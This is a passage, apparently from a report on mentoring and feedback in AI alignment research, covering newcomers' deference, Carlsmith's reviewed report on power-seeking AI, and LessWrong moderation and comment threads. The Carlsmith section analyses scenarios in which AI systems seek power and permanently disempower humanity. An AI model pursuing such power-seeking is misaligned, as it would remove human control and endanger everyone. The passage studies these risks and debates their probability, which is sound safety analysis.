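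Few of the dead scientists had enough control over journals or grants to block outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field. Many of these outsiders were established scientists, with far less reason to be intimidated than a junior choosing a first project. But conceptual alignment has no comparable record, and life scientists can show a sceptical leader an experimental result.

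### How much should a newcomer defer?

Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, compares a belief to a computer-checked proof with gaps in it. In the proof language Lean, a mathematician can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the computer will check the rest as if that step had been proved. Shlegeris wants people to know where their own reasoning has such gaps. Someone may keep believing a claim because the philosopher Nick Bostrom believes it, but they should know that this is their reason, so that they also know what could change their mind.

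He had not done this himself when he first became convinced that AI safety mattered. His argument assumed, among other things, that people could usefully work on the problem before they knew how anyone would build AGI. He still thinks the conclusion was right, but he worries that people who mistake a sketch for a full argument will misapply it and won't notice when somebody refutes it. He once asked a safety researcher how their project would help align powerful AI if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

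Shlegeris also describes two unhealthy cultures, one where people are embarrassed to say that an argument doesn't convince them, and another where they look foolish for trusting anyone. Nanda experienced the second. The advice to form his own view of AI safety made him think he had to work out which research direction was best before he graduated, and he almost gave up on entering the field. He later decided that it is fine to act without such a view, and that forming one takes years.

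Nanda isn't persuaded that thinking for oneself gives a newcomer truer beliefs, since it is fairly easy to find smarter people who have thought about a problem for longer. He values it more for motivation and for making the many small decisions in research. His test for whom to trust is whether they would know if they were wrong. He would therefore rather defer to algebraic geometers, who find out whether their proofs work, than to moral philosophers. Senior conceptual researchers seem closer to the philosophers in this respect.

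It helps to keep two estimates, one based on the arguments alone (the independent impression) and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. EA Forum's *Independent impression* credits several writers with this distinction, including Gregory Lewis, the critic of double crux, and Michael Aird, who wrote about it in 2021. Aird advised stating the independent impression in discussion, even when experts disagree with it, and using the other estimate to make decisions. In the example above, a junior could act on the senior's answer and still report having reached the opposite one, and the senior would then hear all five dissents.

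Other people think newcomers defer too little. One critic of the emphasis on independence argued that naive ideas often spread because beginners learn from each other instead of from anyone experienced. The critic reasoned that if the field has made any progress, its experienced members must know things that newcomers should learn.

That argument works better for known mistakes than for errors the whole community shares. A junior who reinvents a safety proposal that researchers refuted ten years ago needs to hear the refutation. But when Shlegeris wrote that people tend to have better opinions the longer they have been involved in effective altruism, Ngo replied that this fails on any issue the community is systematically wrong about. On those issues, more time in the community makes people's opinions worse, and nobody inside will notice.

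In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt recommends that people working on the hardest conceptual problems study what others have learned but defer as little as possible, above all on background questions that determine what they go on to study. But he also warns against questioning the easiest assumption, such as by asking "what even is alignment?", to avoid hearing what an experienced person is trying to explain.

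Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected to tsvibt's account of his choice. Dai argued that anyone planning a career in the field could have first become an expert on its main strategic questions. Dai also held Yudkowsky partly responsible for writing so confidently and not discouraging the deference that followed. In tsvibt's view, each of the strategic questions would take at least a career, and he couldn't have mastered them when starting out.

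Both are partly right. A newcomer can't answer such questions before choosing a first project, but can write down whose judgment the choice relies on and set a date to revisit the choice. The junior then has a reason to reconsider it before years have gone by.

### What fellows don't tell their mentors

*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* draws on one-to-one conversations with roughly 75 fellows from five research programmes, most of them working on governance. The writer judged that a large fraction could not explain from scratch why AI is dangerous. The programmes last 8 to 12 weeks, mentors usually want work on their own agendas, and future employers want to see a finished paper. The most confused fellows are the least likely to say so, because it feels like admitting they don't belong. These are one person's impressions, and the writer admits to fitting the description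 too.

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, says MATS tells fellows to "download but don't defer" when they learn a mentor's views. A month into the in-person phase, fellows had to submit a plan that named the danger they were targeting and explained how their project would help. Several changed mentors when their interests diverged from their mentors'. Kidd gives no figures on whether fellows became more willing to disagree.

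It may be hard to teach juniors to notice that they are deferring. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, tsvibt describes mentoring newcomers at CFAR, MIRI, MATS and elsewhere. Many went around workshops asking established people what was important, and he never found a way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to".

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Having juniors write down an answer before hearing the senior's has the best experimental support as a way to reduce deference. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) repeated Asch's task and had some students first write their own judgments on a sheet that nobody else would see. These students went along with the group far less than those who had written nothing. But a person who has committed to an answer may also cling to a bad one, so the mentor should make it easy for the junior to change it.

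A mentoring pair can do this with an exercise from Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*. The junior lists research ideas, the mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ones they still disagree about after some reflection. Olah recommends it because a mentor's rating is a quick substitute for months of testing an idea. As with forecasts, the junior should write down their own ratings before seeing the mentor's.

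Some evidence supports having seniors speak last. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, student groups proposed more solutions, though not necessarily better ones, and used more of the available facts when their leader withheld an opinion until the others had spoken. In alignment, juniors have often read the senior's posts and know the senior's opinion before the meeting starts, so having the senior speak last probably works best on new questions.

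The case for a second mentor rests mostly on Asch's finding that people conformed less when they had an ally. Even a mistaken ally helped, so the second mentor needn't be as good as the first. But a second mentor from the same circle may share the first one's errors, and juniors may stay just as silent with one who also writes their references. MATS avoids the second problem by having support staff who don't evaluate fellows, partly to resolve "issues they would not take to their mentor", according to a footnote to Kidd's post. In the 2025 alumni survey, 13 people said one-to-one support from the MATS team had helped them, but the survey had no question about whether it made them more candid.

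Anonymous questions look less promising for a small team. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment conformed less when they answered anonymously from separate cubicles, but they still conformed, partly because people assume that a unanimous group knows something. On a team of three or four, the senior can usually guess who asked. The senior also can't ask an anonymous junior what they meant. A fellowship with a hundred people could easily collect questions for a talk this way.

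One good field experiment supports having seniors publish their mistakes. Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) randomly assigned some team leaders to ask their teams for criticism, and others to tell their teams about criticism they had received. A year later, only the teams whose leaders had shared criticism showed a lasting rise in psychological safety. The teams weren't doing research, and feeling safe isn't the same as raising a good objection. Still, the result gives mentors reason to doubt that saying "please tell me if you disagree" is enough.

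Some senior alignment researchers already admit their mistakes. Shlegeris admits to having repeated arguments he turned out not to understand, and Nanda says that some of his past research wasn't particularly useful. It would probably help juniors more to read about a senior's mistake that someone less senior caught, with the objection quoted and the senior's wrong first reply included.

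## A report published with its reviews: Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith came close to doing this. In April 2021, while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research, he shared a long report on whether AI systems could permanently take power from humanity. Open Philanthropy asked other people to review it, and Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews online with some of his replies. By May 2022 he had more than doubled his main estimate of the risk.

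### Six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith broke the argument for the danger into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it are true.

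| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
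| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded this to 5% and said he would probably add a point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises.

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure, which a critic can dispute. His 20% doubt about incentives, for example, came mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the work without any of them planning strategically. A reader who disagrees with a figure can also change it and recalculate the total, which doubles if premise 3 is doubled to 80%.

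Carlsmith told readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it.

### The reviewers

Four of the reviewers were academic philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Soares ran MIRI. Ben Garfinkel studied AI governance at Oxford. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on forecasting AI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, and Neel Nanda were near the start of their careers. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist stayed anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but declined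 to make it public in this format.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities, on the grounds that even these are better than words like "plausible". Reviewers could email or call Carlsmith while they read. Open Philanthropy said in the form Aschenbrenner filled in that it would share the answers with Carlsmith by default, but it offered an address at the foundation for anything private. That would help a junior reviewer who didn't want to criticise Carlsmith directly, though a major funder would still see the criticism.

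The table gives their answers as percentages, with Carlsmith's for comparison.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
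| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Computer scientist | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | <1 | <0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares, who used a shorter version of the argument, had the highest total, at more than 77%. The lowest was one in five million.

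### Locating a dispute by division

Lifland's final estimate was 30% and the anonymous engineer's was 2%. Dividing Lifland's figure for each premise by the engineer's gives 0.72, 1.8, 0.94, 9, 0.89 and 1.36, which multiply to about 13. Premise 4 contributes a factor of 9, and the other five together contribute about 1.5. Changing the engineer's answer on premise 4 from 10% to 90% would raise the total from 2% to 20%.

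The engineer's main reason for optimism on that premise was that smaller accidents would warn people in time. The two could therefore talk about warnings and skip the question of when such AI will arrive, on which the engineer was the more pessimistic. Readers can use the table to see where to look for a crux before anyone has had a conversation.

It can also mislead by making Thorstad's 0.1% on premise 3 look like the main source of his tiny total. In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith reported that Thorstad now thought even one in five million was "too generous" and wasn't convinced that it made sense to estimate AI risk at all. Carlsmith suspected that this last doubt was the bigger crux, but no column records it. Thorstad later developed part of his criticism in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He also co-edited the book for which Carlsmith wrote a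 shorter version of the report.

### Soares and the trouble with multiplying

Soares had the longest published exchange with Carlsmith about the report. According to MIRI, his comments date from 2 to 13 September 2021, so he was working on them while moderating the first debates between Ngo and Yudkowsky. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was far higher.

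Soares worked from a three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith gave 65% to the relevant AI systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe ones, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing a catastrophe. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. They differ most on the last premise.

Soares thought things would go wrong if alignment took longer than the time between one team building a dangerous system and somebody using one, even if alignment wasn't extraordinarily hard. Carlsmith didn't expect dangerous systems to arrive so suddenly, because he thought researchers would first spend years working with weaker systems and learning from what went wrong.

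Soares also thought that very few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so disasters that served as warnings would be rare. If one did happen, he expected people to fail to act on it. He said Covid had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he was willing to bet that governments still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

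Carlsmith found the virus example "fairly compelling", and had already been considering raising his probability for premise 5, because systems that could do so much damage might well be able to disempower humanity. But he pointed to the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares granted that this might be enough, but he didn't expect an AI to be just capable enough to kill that many and no more, which changed the question from how people respond to disasters to how quickly AI abilities grow.

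Soares also objected to the form of the argument. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so an argument with *n* steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. He called this the "multi-stage fallacy" and worried that it explained most of Carlsmith's 5%. He then tried the six-step version himself and got 69%, lower than his 77%, which he took as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

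Carlsmith had also stated the argument in terms of survival to guard against framing biases, which gave a 95% chance of survival. Soares replied that this version makes survival easy, because humanity survives if any one step towards disaster fails. He sketched another argument, in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone equally eager to seem uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of survival.

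Carlsmith found this helpful but said humanity might survive without all three. He also argued that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as the claim that someone will be struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. The skill is to divide an argument where its uncertainties are separate, and to make anything that connects several steps its own premise. He called this "discriminating taste", which is close to what this report calls research judgment.

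### A small test

Suppose a disaster requires three things to go wrong, and that each is much more likely if the world's institutions are incompetent. There is a 50% chance that they are. If so, each step goes wrong 90% of the time, and otherwise only 10% of the time. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is nearly three times higher:

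0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

But multiplication gives the right answer if the person doing it updates the later probabilities instead of leaving them at 50%. Once one thing has gone wrong, the institutions are probably incompetent, so the next step should get 82%, and the one after that 89%. Then 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 also comes to 36.5%.

One premise coming true can also make a later one less likely. For example, a trillion-dollar disaster, which would satisfy premise 4, could frighten governments into acting and so make premise 5 less likely. Someone who ignores this effect will get an overall probability that is too high.

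Soares has identified a real danger, but the number of steps in the argument doesn't show whether Carlsmith raised his figures enough. Carlsmith did say that premises 2 and 3 made premise 4 a lot more likely, though he may still have adjusted too little.

The reviews contain a little evidence for Soares's view. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In 2023, 21 superforecasters also reviewed the report. Their median answers to the six questions multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for all six premises being true was 1%. Both comparisons are imperfect, because Kokotajlo may have been counting catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and the product of a group's median answers needn't equal its median overall estimate. Carlsmith's own three-step version gave 5%, the same as his six-step version, but he wrote it when he was already used to thinking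 in six steps.

Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, raised a simpler objection in the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed to him like a lot of confidence. Another commenter replied that predicting a catastrophe and predicting its absence aren't symmetrical, because most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen. The commenter added that if one cause would make several steps succeed together, people should argue about that cause directly. Carlsmith asked Bensinger which takeover scenarios the report's premises left out, and doubted that those scenarios made up more than half of the risk.

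### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He explained the change in the 2023 essay. His earlier estimates of a 65% chance that the systems would be feasible and a 5% chance of catastrophe implied that if people did develop them, there was about a 92% chance that humanity would be fine. When he imagined actually facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than those odds warranted, and he thought he should take that future fear into account now. In a footnote, he thanked Kokotajlo for pointing out some of these issues years earlier.

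The correction is unusual because Carlsmith made it after noticing that his answers to two questions didn't fit together, not after someone refuted a premise. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell which he changed. If he changed only premise 5, which he had told Soares he might raise, it would have had to go from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10%.

The superforecasters' 1% estimate changed Carlsmith's view only slightly. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to defer to their numbers on such long-term questions. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than he had been about the first three premises, but they gave much lower figures for the last three. The largest proportional difference was on premise 5, which they put at 5% and he had put at 40%.

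### Using the reviews as a junior

Every reviewer responds to the same argument, so a junior can estimate the six probabilities, read a review and then try again, which would be hard with a chat log. It is best to make the first estimates before looking at Carlsmith's. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah did this for the Alignment Newsletter and got an overall probability of 3%, which he then raised to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated premise 4.

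Having several critics also helps a junior researcher tell a common objection from one person's worry. Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Wallace all expected such AI to take longer than Carlsmith did. No reviewer had to disagree with Soares in person, and Nanda's 9% appears in the same column as everyone else's total. But the reviewers weren't fully independent. They had all read the report, and four of them gave premise 2 the same 80% that Carlsmith did. Aschenbrenner matched him on three premises in a row. Lifland had also read Soares's comments before he made a similar complaint about how Carlsmith divided the argument.

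Carlsmith's replies are more considered than most of what Ngo and Yudkowsky wrote to each other. He takes Soares's points one at a time and says whether he finds each convincing, and sometimes what example would help him understand it. His replies are a reasonable model for a junior researcher learning to accept part of an objection.

The reviews mostly lack follow-up questions. The anonymous computer scientist gave premise 6 a probability of less than 0.1%, while nearly everyone else who answered gave it at least 70%. Carlsmith notes in his summary that the reviewer may have misread the premise, which someone could have found out in a minute of conversation. Soares wrote a series of guesses beginning with "perhaps" about why Carlsmith was hopeful about alignment, and admitted that some back-and-forth would be easier. Carlsmith then told him that there was no single reason, and that he was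 somewhat more optimistic than Soares about many things, which added up.

Readers don't see anyone's first reaction either. Soares answered some of Carlsmith's replies quickly but didn't want to tidy up those answers for publication. Bensinger summarised them instead, and any hesitation or irritation in them was lost.

### The same premise in 2025

People were still arguing about the report four years later. Under Shlegeris's LessWrong post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (2025), Yudkowsky mocked the 5% estimate as an example of the multi-stage fallacy, saying the report gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. A commenter who also thought the report suffered from the fallacy replied that he had misdescribed Premise 2, which was about strong incentives to build a much narrower class of systems. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

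The commenter gave the premise about 90%. Someone else offered to bet against that, since companies were already spending huge sums on such systems. The commenter explained that they meant incentives at the time when people could build the systems, when some other design might work better, and then moved to perhaps 95%. The commissioned reviews lack this sort of follow-up, which took only a few messages. The exchange also exposed a problem with the premise when one participant searched the report and found little to indicate what counts as a "strong" incentive. The reviewers' probabilities for the premise range from Thorstad's 20% to the 100% that Soares gave when he tried the six-step version, and some of that spread may come from different readings of "strong".

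## Comment threads on newcomers' posts

Open Philanthropy recruited Carlsmith's reviewers and gave them a form to fill in. A junior researcher without a foundation's support usually publishes a post on LessWrong and waits for comments. The comments are free, can come from anyone in the field and stay public, so later readers can learn from them. But the researcher first has to get the post onto the site, and then somebody has to want to answer it.

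### Getting onto the site

A LessWrong moderator reviews every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. Since 2023 the site has kept a public page of what it rejects, usually with a reason. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists the standard reasons, including introductory AI material with nothing new, ignoring earlier discussion of the topic, muddled reasoning, and an opening that doesn't make the main point clear. When the moderator ticks a box, the author receives a longer explanation, sometimes with a personal note.

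This is feedback of a sort, but a junior can't tell from a standard message about muddled reasoning which step was muddled. Moderators have little time to be more specific. One of them said in early 2026 that the site was getting about a dozen posts a day that were obviously written by AI, and that the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them. That is 25 to 75 seconds per post. The moderator linked to twelve such posts from the previous twelve hours. For comparison, a critic of the policy counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026, about 18 a day, most of them presumably by existing members.

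LessWrong doesn't seem to publish a rejection rate for first posts. During a couple of weeks when moderators were checking each new comment, they rejected about nine a day, while two or three a day from newish users met the standard, so roughly four in five failed. Most first posts probably fail too, given how many are machine-written, but that is weak evidence about the chances of someone who wrote their own post and read the earlier discussion.

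The moderators encourage newcomers to try posting anyway, since a rejection hurts less than downvotes from many strangers. They also advise starting with something short. LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* compares a first post to an admissions essay and suggests opening with about three sentences that make clear who the post is for and what its core point is.

*LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023) explains why moderators reject a larger share of good posts as submissions increase. A moderator of a given skill can accept fewer bad posts only by rejecting more good ones. Suppose 20 newcomers submit posts in a day, five of them good, and the moderator judges nine in ten of each kind correctly. On average, 4.5 good posts and 1.5 bad ones get through, so three-quarters of the accepted posts are good. If the number of bad posts rises from 15 to 95, the same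 moderator accepts 9.5 bad ones, and the good share falls to 32%. A stricter moderator might accept only 1% of the bad posts but also only half of the good ones. The good share would recover to 72%, but a good post's chance of rejection would rise from 10% to 50%.

### Text written with AI

In March 2025, LessWrong told established users who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to vouch for the result. First-time writers could not use AI text.

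LessWrong's 2026 policy lets users include any amount of AI text in blocks labelled with the model's name. Text that a person wrote and an AI substantially revised counts as AI text, but lightly edited text doesn't, and neither do facts or arguments that an AI helped to find. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. This now applies to established users as well, and the moderators have lowered the threshold. A newcomer's post that consists mostly of labelled blocks is still unlikely to be approved.

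The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author shouldn't have to answer that they didn't write that sentence and, on reflection, aren't confident of it. This matters even more when a junior posts to get feedback, because a commenter who finds the flaw in a paragraph that a model wrote hasn't corrected the junior's reasoning.

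Neel Nanda objected that the rule treats very different uses of language models alike. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model clean it up in his style, and edits the result. He read the rule as requiring the label on several of his most popular posts, and thought readers would take it as a warning of low quality. Moderators replied that dictation was fine, and that those posts had scored zero on the detector. When Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by every word, Habryka said he had been surprised by how badly people, including some with high karma, judge whether they do.

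Another critic argued that the policy would push automated alignment research elsewhere, because authors would have to produce something good and also persuade readers to look inside a block they had learned to skip. The moderators accept that drawback for now. One moderator was very confident that a looser rule would cause a "pretty quick collapse of the platform".

### Votes and membership

Readers can give a comment a karma vote to show they want to see more like it, and a separate agreement vote to show they think it is right. Only karma affects the author's standing, so in principle a junior can gain standing by making an unpopular argument well. Votes from long-standing members with high karma count for more, and the site limits how often people with low or negative karma can post.

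The Alignment Forum is more selective and has its own karma. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, the Forum had 50 to 100 members in 2021, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Working professionally on alignment wasn't enough to qualify for membership. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly and get a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation for rejections. While a post awaits a decision, it appears on LessWrong, and discussion there by several members counts in its favour.

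Before that change, a researcher who had published safety papers at AI conferences complained that it had been easier to get a paper into a conference than a post onto the Forum. Habryka replied that the team had considered him for membership and decided he didn't yet meet the bar. He admitted that the team might have a blind spot about the researcher's field, the study of what happens inside AI models. He estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time people.

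### Kwa and the history of science

When Thomas Kwa published the dialogue about his year at MIRI, he hoped to start a discussion about, among other things, whether a lack of deconfusion is what holds alignment back. In the dialogue he had argued from the history of science that data usually helps more than theory:

- Neuroscientists had told him that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would advance their field much more than a theoretical breakthrough.
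- Einstein found relativity with very little data, but people could have found it easily if they had seen satellite clocks drifting, light bending around galaxies and gravitational waves.
- In the 1940s and 1950s, theorists such as John von Neumann tried to work out the basis of heredity from first principles and didn't get far, whereas Crick, Franklin and Watson found the structure of DNA using X-ray data from crystals.

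A user called aysja, who had studied neuroscience as an undergraduate and a graduate student, quoted these passages and answered them one by one. Neuroscientists, aysja argued, have spent a century collecting ever finer data and still understand little, because without a theory they don't know which facts to collect. While researching whether the brain's cortex runs the same algorithm throughout, aysja had found a huge literature on its structure but almost nothing in it that addressed the question. On relativity, aysja thought Kwa underestimated how hard new concepts are. Darwin took more than a year to get from animal breeders' selection to natural selection, a step that looks small to anyone who already knows the answer. aysja also objected that the DNA story left out Erwin Schrödinger, who had argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal", stable but not endlessly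 repeating. Crick and Watson both credited him with guiding their search.

Kwa withdrew his account of relativity. He had thought that the hard part was finding the Lorentz transformations, the equations that relate measurements made by observers moving at different speeds, and that drifting satellite clocks would have made them obvious. But Hendrik Lorentz worked them out between 1892 and 1904 without arriving at the theory, which Einstein published in 1905. Kwa also admitted that he had missed how theory guides experiment. Nobody would have built gravitational wave detectors without relativity, so one of the observations on his list depended on the theory it was supposed to lead to.

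He also gave up the general lesson. He now thought that a lack of theory had held back both physics and biology early on, when deconfusion was productive, and that experiment became the bottleneck only later. He wasn't sure what this implied for AI, and he still rejected aysja's claim that practically no one looks for theories in biology.

Other readers also checked aysja's claims. One pointed out that DNA inside a cell isn't a crystal, so Schrödinger's argument that it had to be one to be stable looked wrong, even though his guess was useful. In the original criticism, aysja had also mentioned in passing that people had steam engines before they knew about thermodynamics. Ngo had made the same point in 2021 but dropped it when Yudkowsky contradicted him.

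The correction worked partly because people can look up dates in history, unlike most claims in conceptual alignment. The exchange removed some bad support for Kwa's view without settling how much deconfusion the field needs. It also wasn't what a newcomer can typically expect. Many people read the dialogue because of what it revealed about Soares, and Kwa said he was a bit sad that most of the comments were about that rather than research.

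### A prediction about bacteria

Readers of the 14 September debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what expected utility theory predicts, a question the debate had left open. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher whose plans a grant evaluator had struggled to understand, wrote that he recognised the kind of deep theory Yudkowsky meant but knew no quick way to make others see it. When a reader asked what he would count as a nontrivial prediction, Wentworth gave an example.

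A bacterium needs energy and various chemicals, and can often turn chemical A into B or B back into A, depending on which is scarce. Wentworth predicted that at any moment we should be able to assign a value to each chemical and each unit of energy such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose outputs are worth less than its inputs.

Suppose that making B from A uses one unit of energy, and that the reverse reaction gives none back. Let *a*, *b* and *e* be the values of A, B and the energy. The cell should run the first reaction only if *a* + *e* is at most *b*, and the second only if *b* is at most *a*. Both can hold only if *e* is zero or less, meaning that energy is worthless to the cell. So if a biologist finds the cell running both reactions at once, no set of values in which energy is worth something fits its behavior. Yudkowsky's agent with the apples and oranges has the same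 problem, but someone could check for this version in a laboratory. The same test works for loops with dozens of steps, where the waste would be much harder to spot by eye.

Another reader doubted that a failure would count against expected utility theory, because Wentworth had said that an exception would most likely reveal something useful the cell was doing that biologists hadn't yet understood. Wentworth answered that this was a prediction too, and that it would count heavily against the theory if biologists investigated an exception and found nothing of the kind. A third reader compared this to how someone shown an engine that seems too efficient looks for a hidden source of energy before doubting thermodynamics.

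Biochemists know of such loops, which they call futile cycles, and often explain them as a way for the cell to respond faster or produce heat. Wentworth had allowed for such exceptions, though he expected few in metabolism. Whether each one is a failure or a discovery depends on how good its explanation is.

The thread didn't settle the question. Ngo had asked for predictions that had already come true, and Wentworth said he hadn't seen any results on his. Natural selection also gives biologists a reason to expect cells not to waste energy, even without utility theory. And even complete success with bacteria wouldn't show that training makes AI systems efficient in the same way, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. Still, Wentworth had replaced "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe" with a claim that a sceptic can test. Ngo joined the thread and said he still didn't know whether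 Yudkowsky found the idea more compelling than he did because Yudkowsky understood it better or because they trusted abstractions to different degrees.

### Complaints about the comments

Many newcomers' posts get no comments, and this is the usual complaint, though the evidence is anecdotal. One user was frustrated that people often miss medium-quality AI posts on LessWrong, and another assumed that a badly written post gets no feedback. Silence is hard to learn from because the cause could be a wrong argument, a dull title or a busy week.

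People also suspect that votes reward familiar views. The separate agreement vote is meant to prevent this, and one user said they would be happy with high karma and low agreement, since it would mean they were adding a perspective that others valued. But the incentive to express familiar views remains. Another user noticed that people whose posting the site has restricted can escape the restriction fastest by writing inoffensive comments. Without figures on how often well-argued dissent gets downvoted, it's hard to say how large the effect is.

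There is better evidence that a known name helps. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator listed the ways people had become members in the Forum's early years. One was writing good comments that others promoted, and another was having a name the moderator recognised for good alignment work. Relying on familiar names is a sensible shortcut for a busy moderator, but it means a newcomer who writes the same comment waits longer.

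A rejected newcomer alleged gatekeeping in *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, a post on a neighbouring forum. Someone there replied that the thoughts in the rejected post seemed pretty scattered. This one case can't show whether the moderators are fair, but anyone can check their public list of rejections. One reader who did so when the list first appeared respected the moderators more afterwards.

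The longest argument has been about blunt criticism. In August 2025 Oliver Habryka banned Said Achmiz, a prolific critic, for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka describes a pattern in which Achmiz would ask a short question that implied the author had been careless, dismiss the long answer, and leave the author feeling that much of the site hated them. Habryka guesses that answering a criticism well takes about five times as long as writing it. If that's right, a junior would need more than four hours to answer five critics who each spent ten minutes on the post.

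He also observed that few people vote deep in a thread. By about the third reply, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a small group of very active users, whose votes carry extra weight. An author whose replies are voted down may think the whole site disagrees, when only a handful of people have voted.

Zack M. Davis, who has written more than a hundred posts for the site, replied in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) that a forum can't make people improve their arguments without criticism they would rather not receive. He noted that the typical complaint Habryka reported was that critics attacked unimportant points, not that they were wrong. Davis also described how Achmiz's persistence had improved his own writing. Readers had misunderstood the conclusion of a post he had worked on for months, so he emailed Achmiz about a rewrite. Achmiz kept objecting to an analogy Davis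 liked until Davis cut it. The passage became clearer but less engaging, and Davis thought most people would have dropped the objection to spare his feelings.

Habryka and Davis both rely mostly on their own experience. Habryka says that critics like Achmiz drive authors away, but Achmiz disputes how many authors have said this about him, and people who leave quietly are hard to count. Davis's example supports persistent private criticism between friends when the author has asked for it. A newcomer who gets the same questions from a stranger in public can't easily tell whether the critic wants to understand the argument or to expose its author. The critic could help by stating that aim and saying whether the objection threatens the conclusion or only a detail.

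### Organised reviewing

In early 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to write the careful reviews that comment threads rarely contain. Shimi had noticed that he and others mostly commented on posts close to their own research, or used a post as a starting point for their own ideas. The three planned to review many Alignment Forum posts in depth, ask authors and readers which reviews helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official review process.

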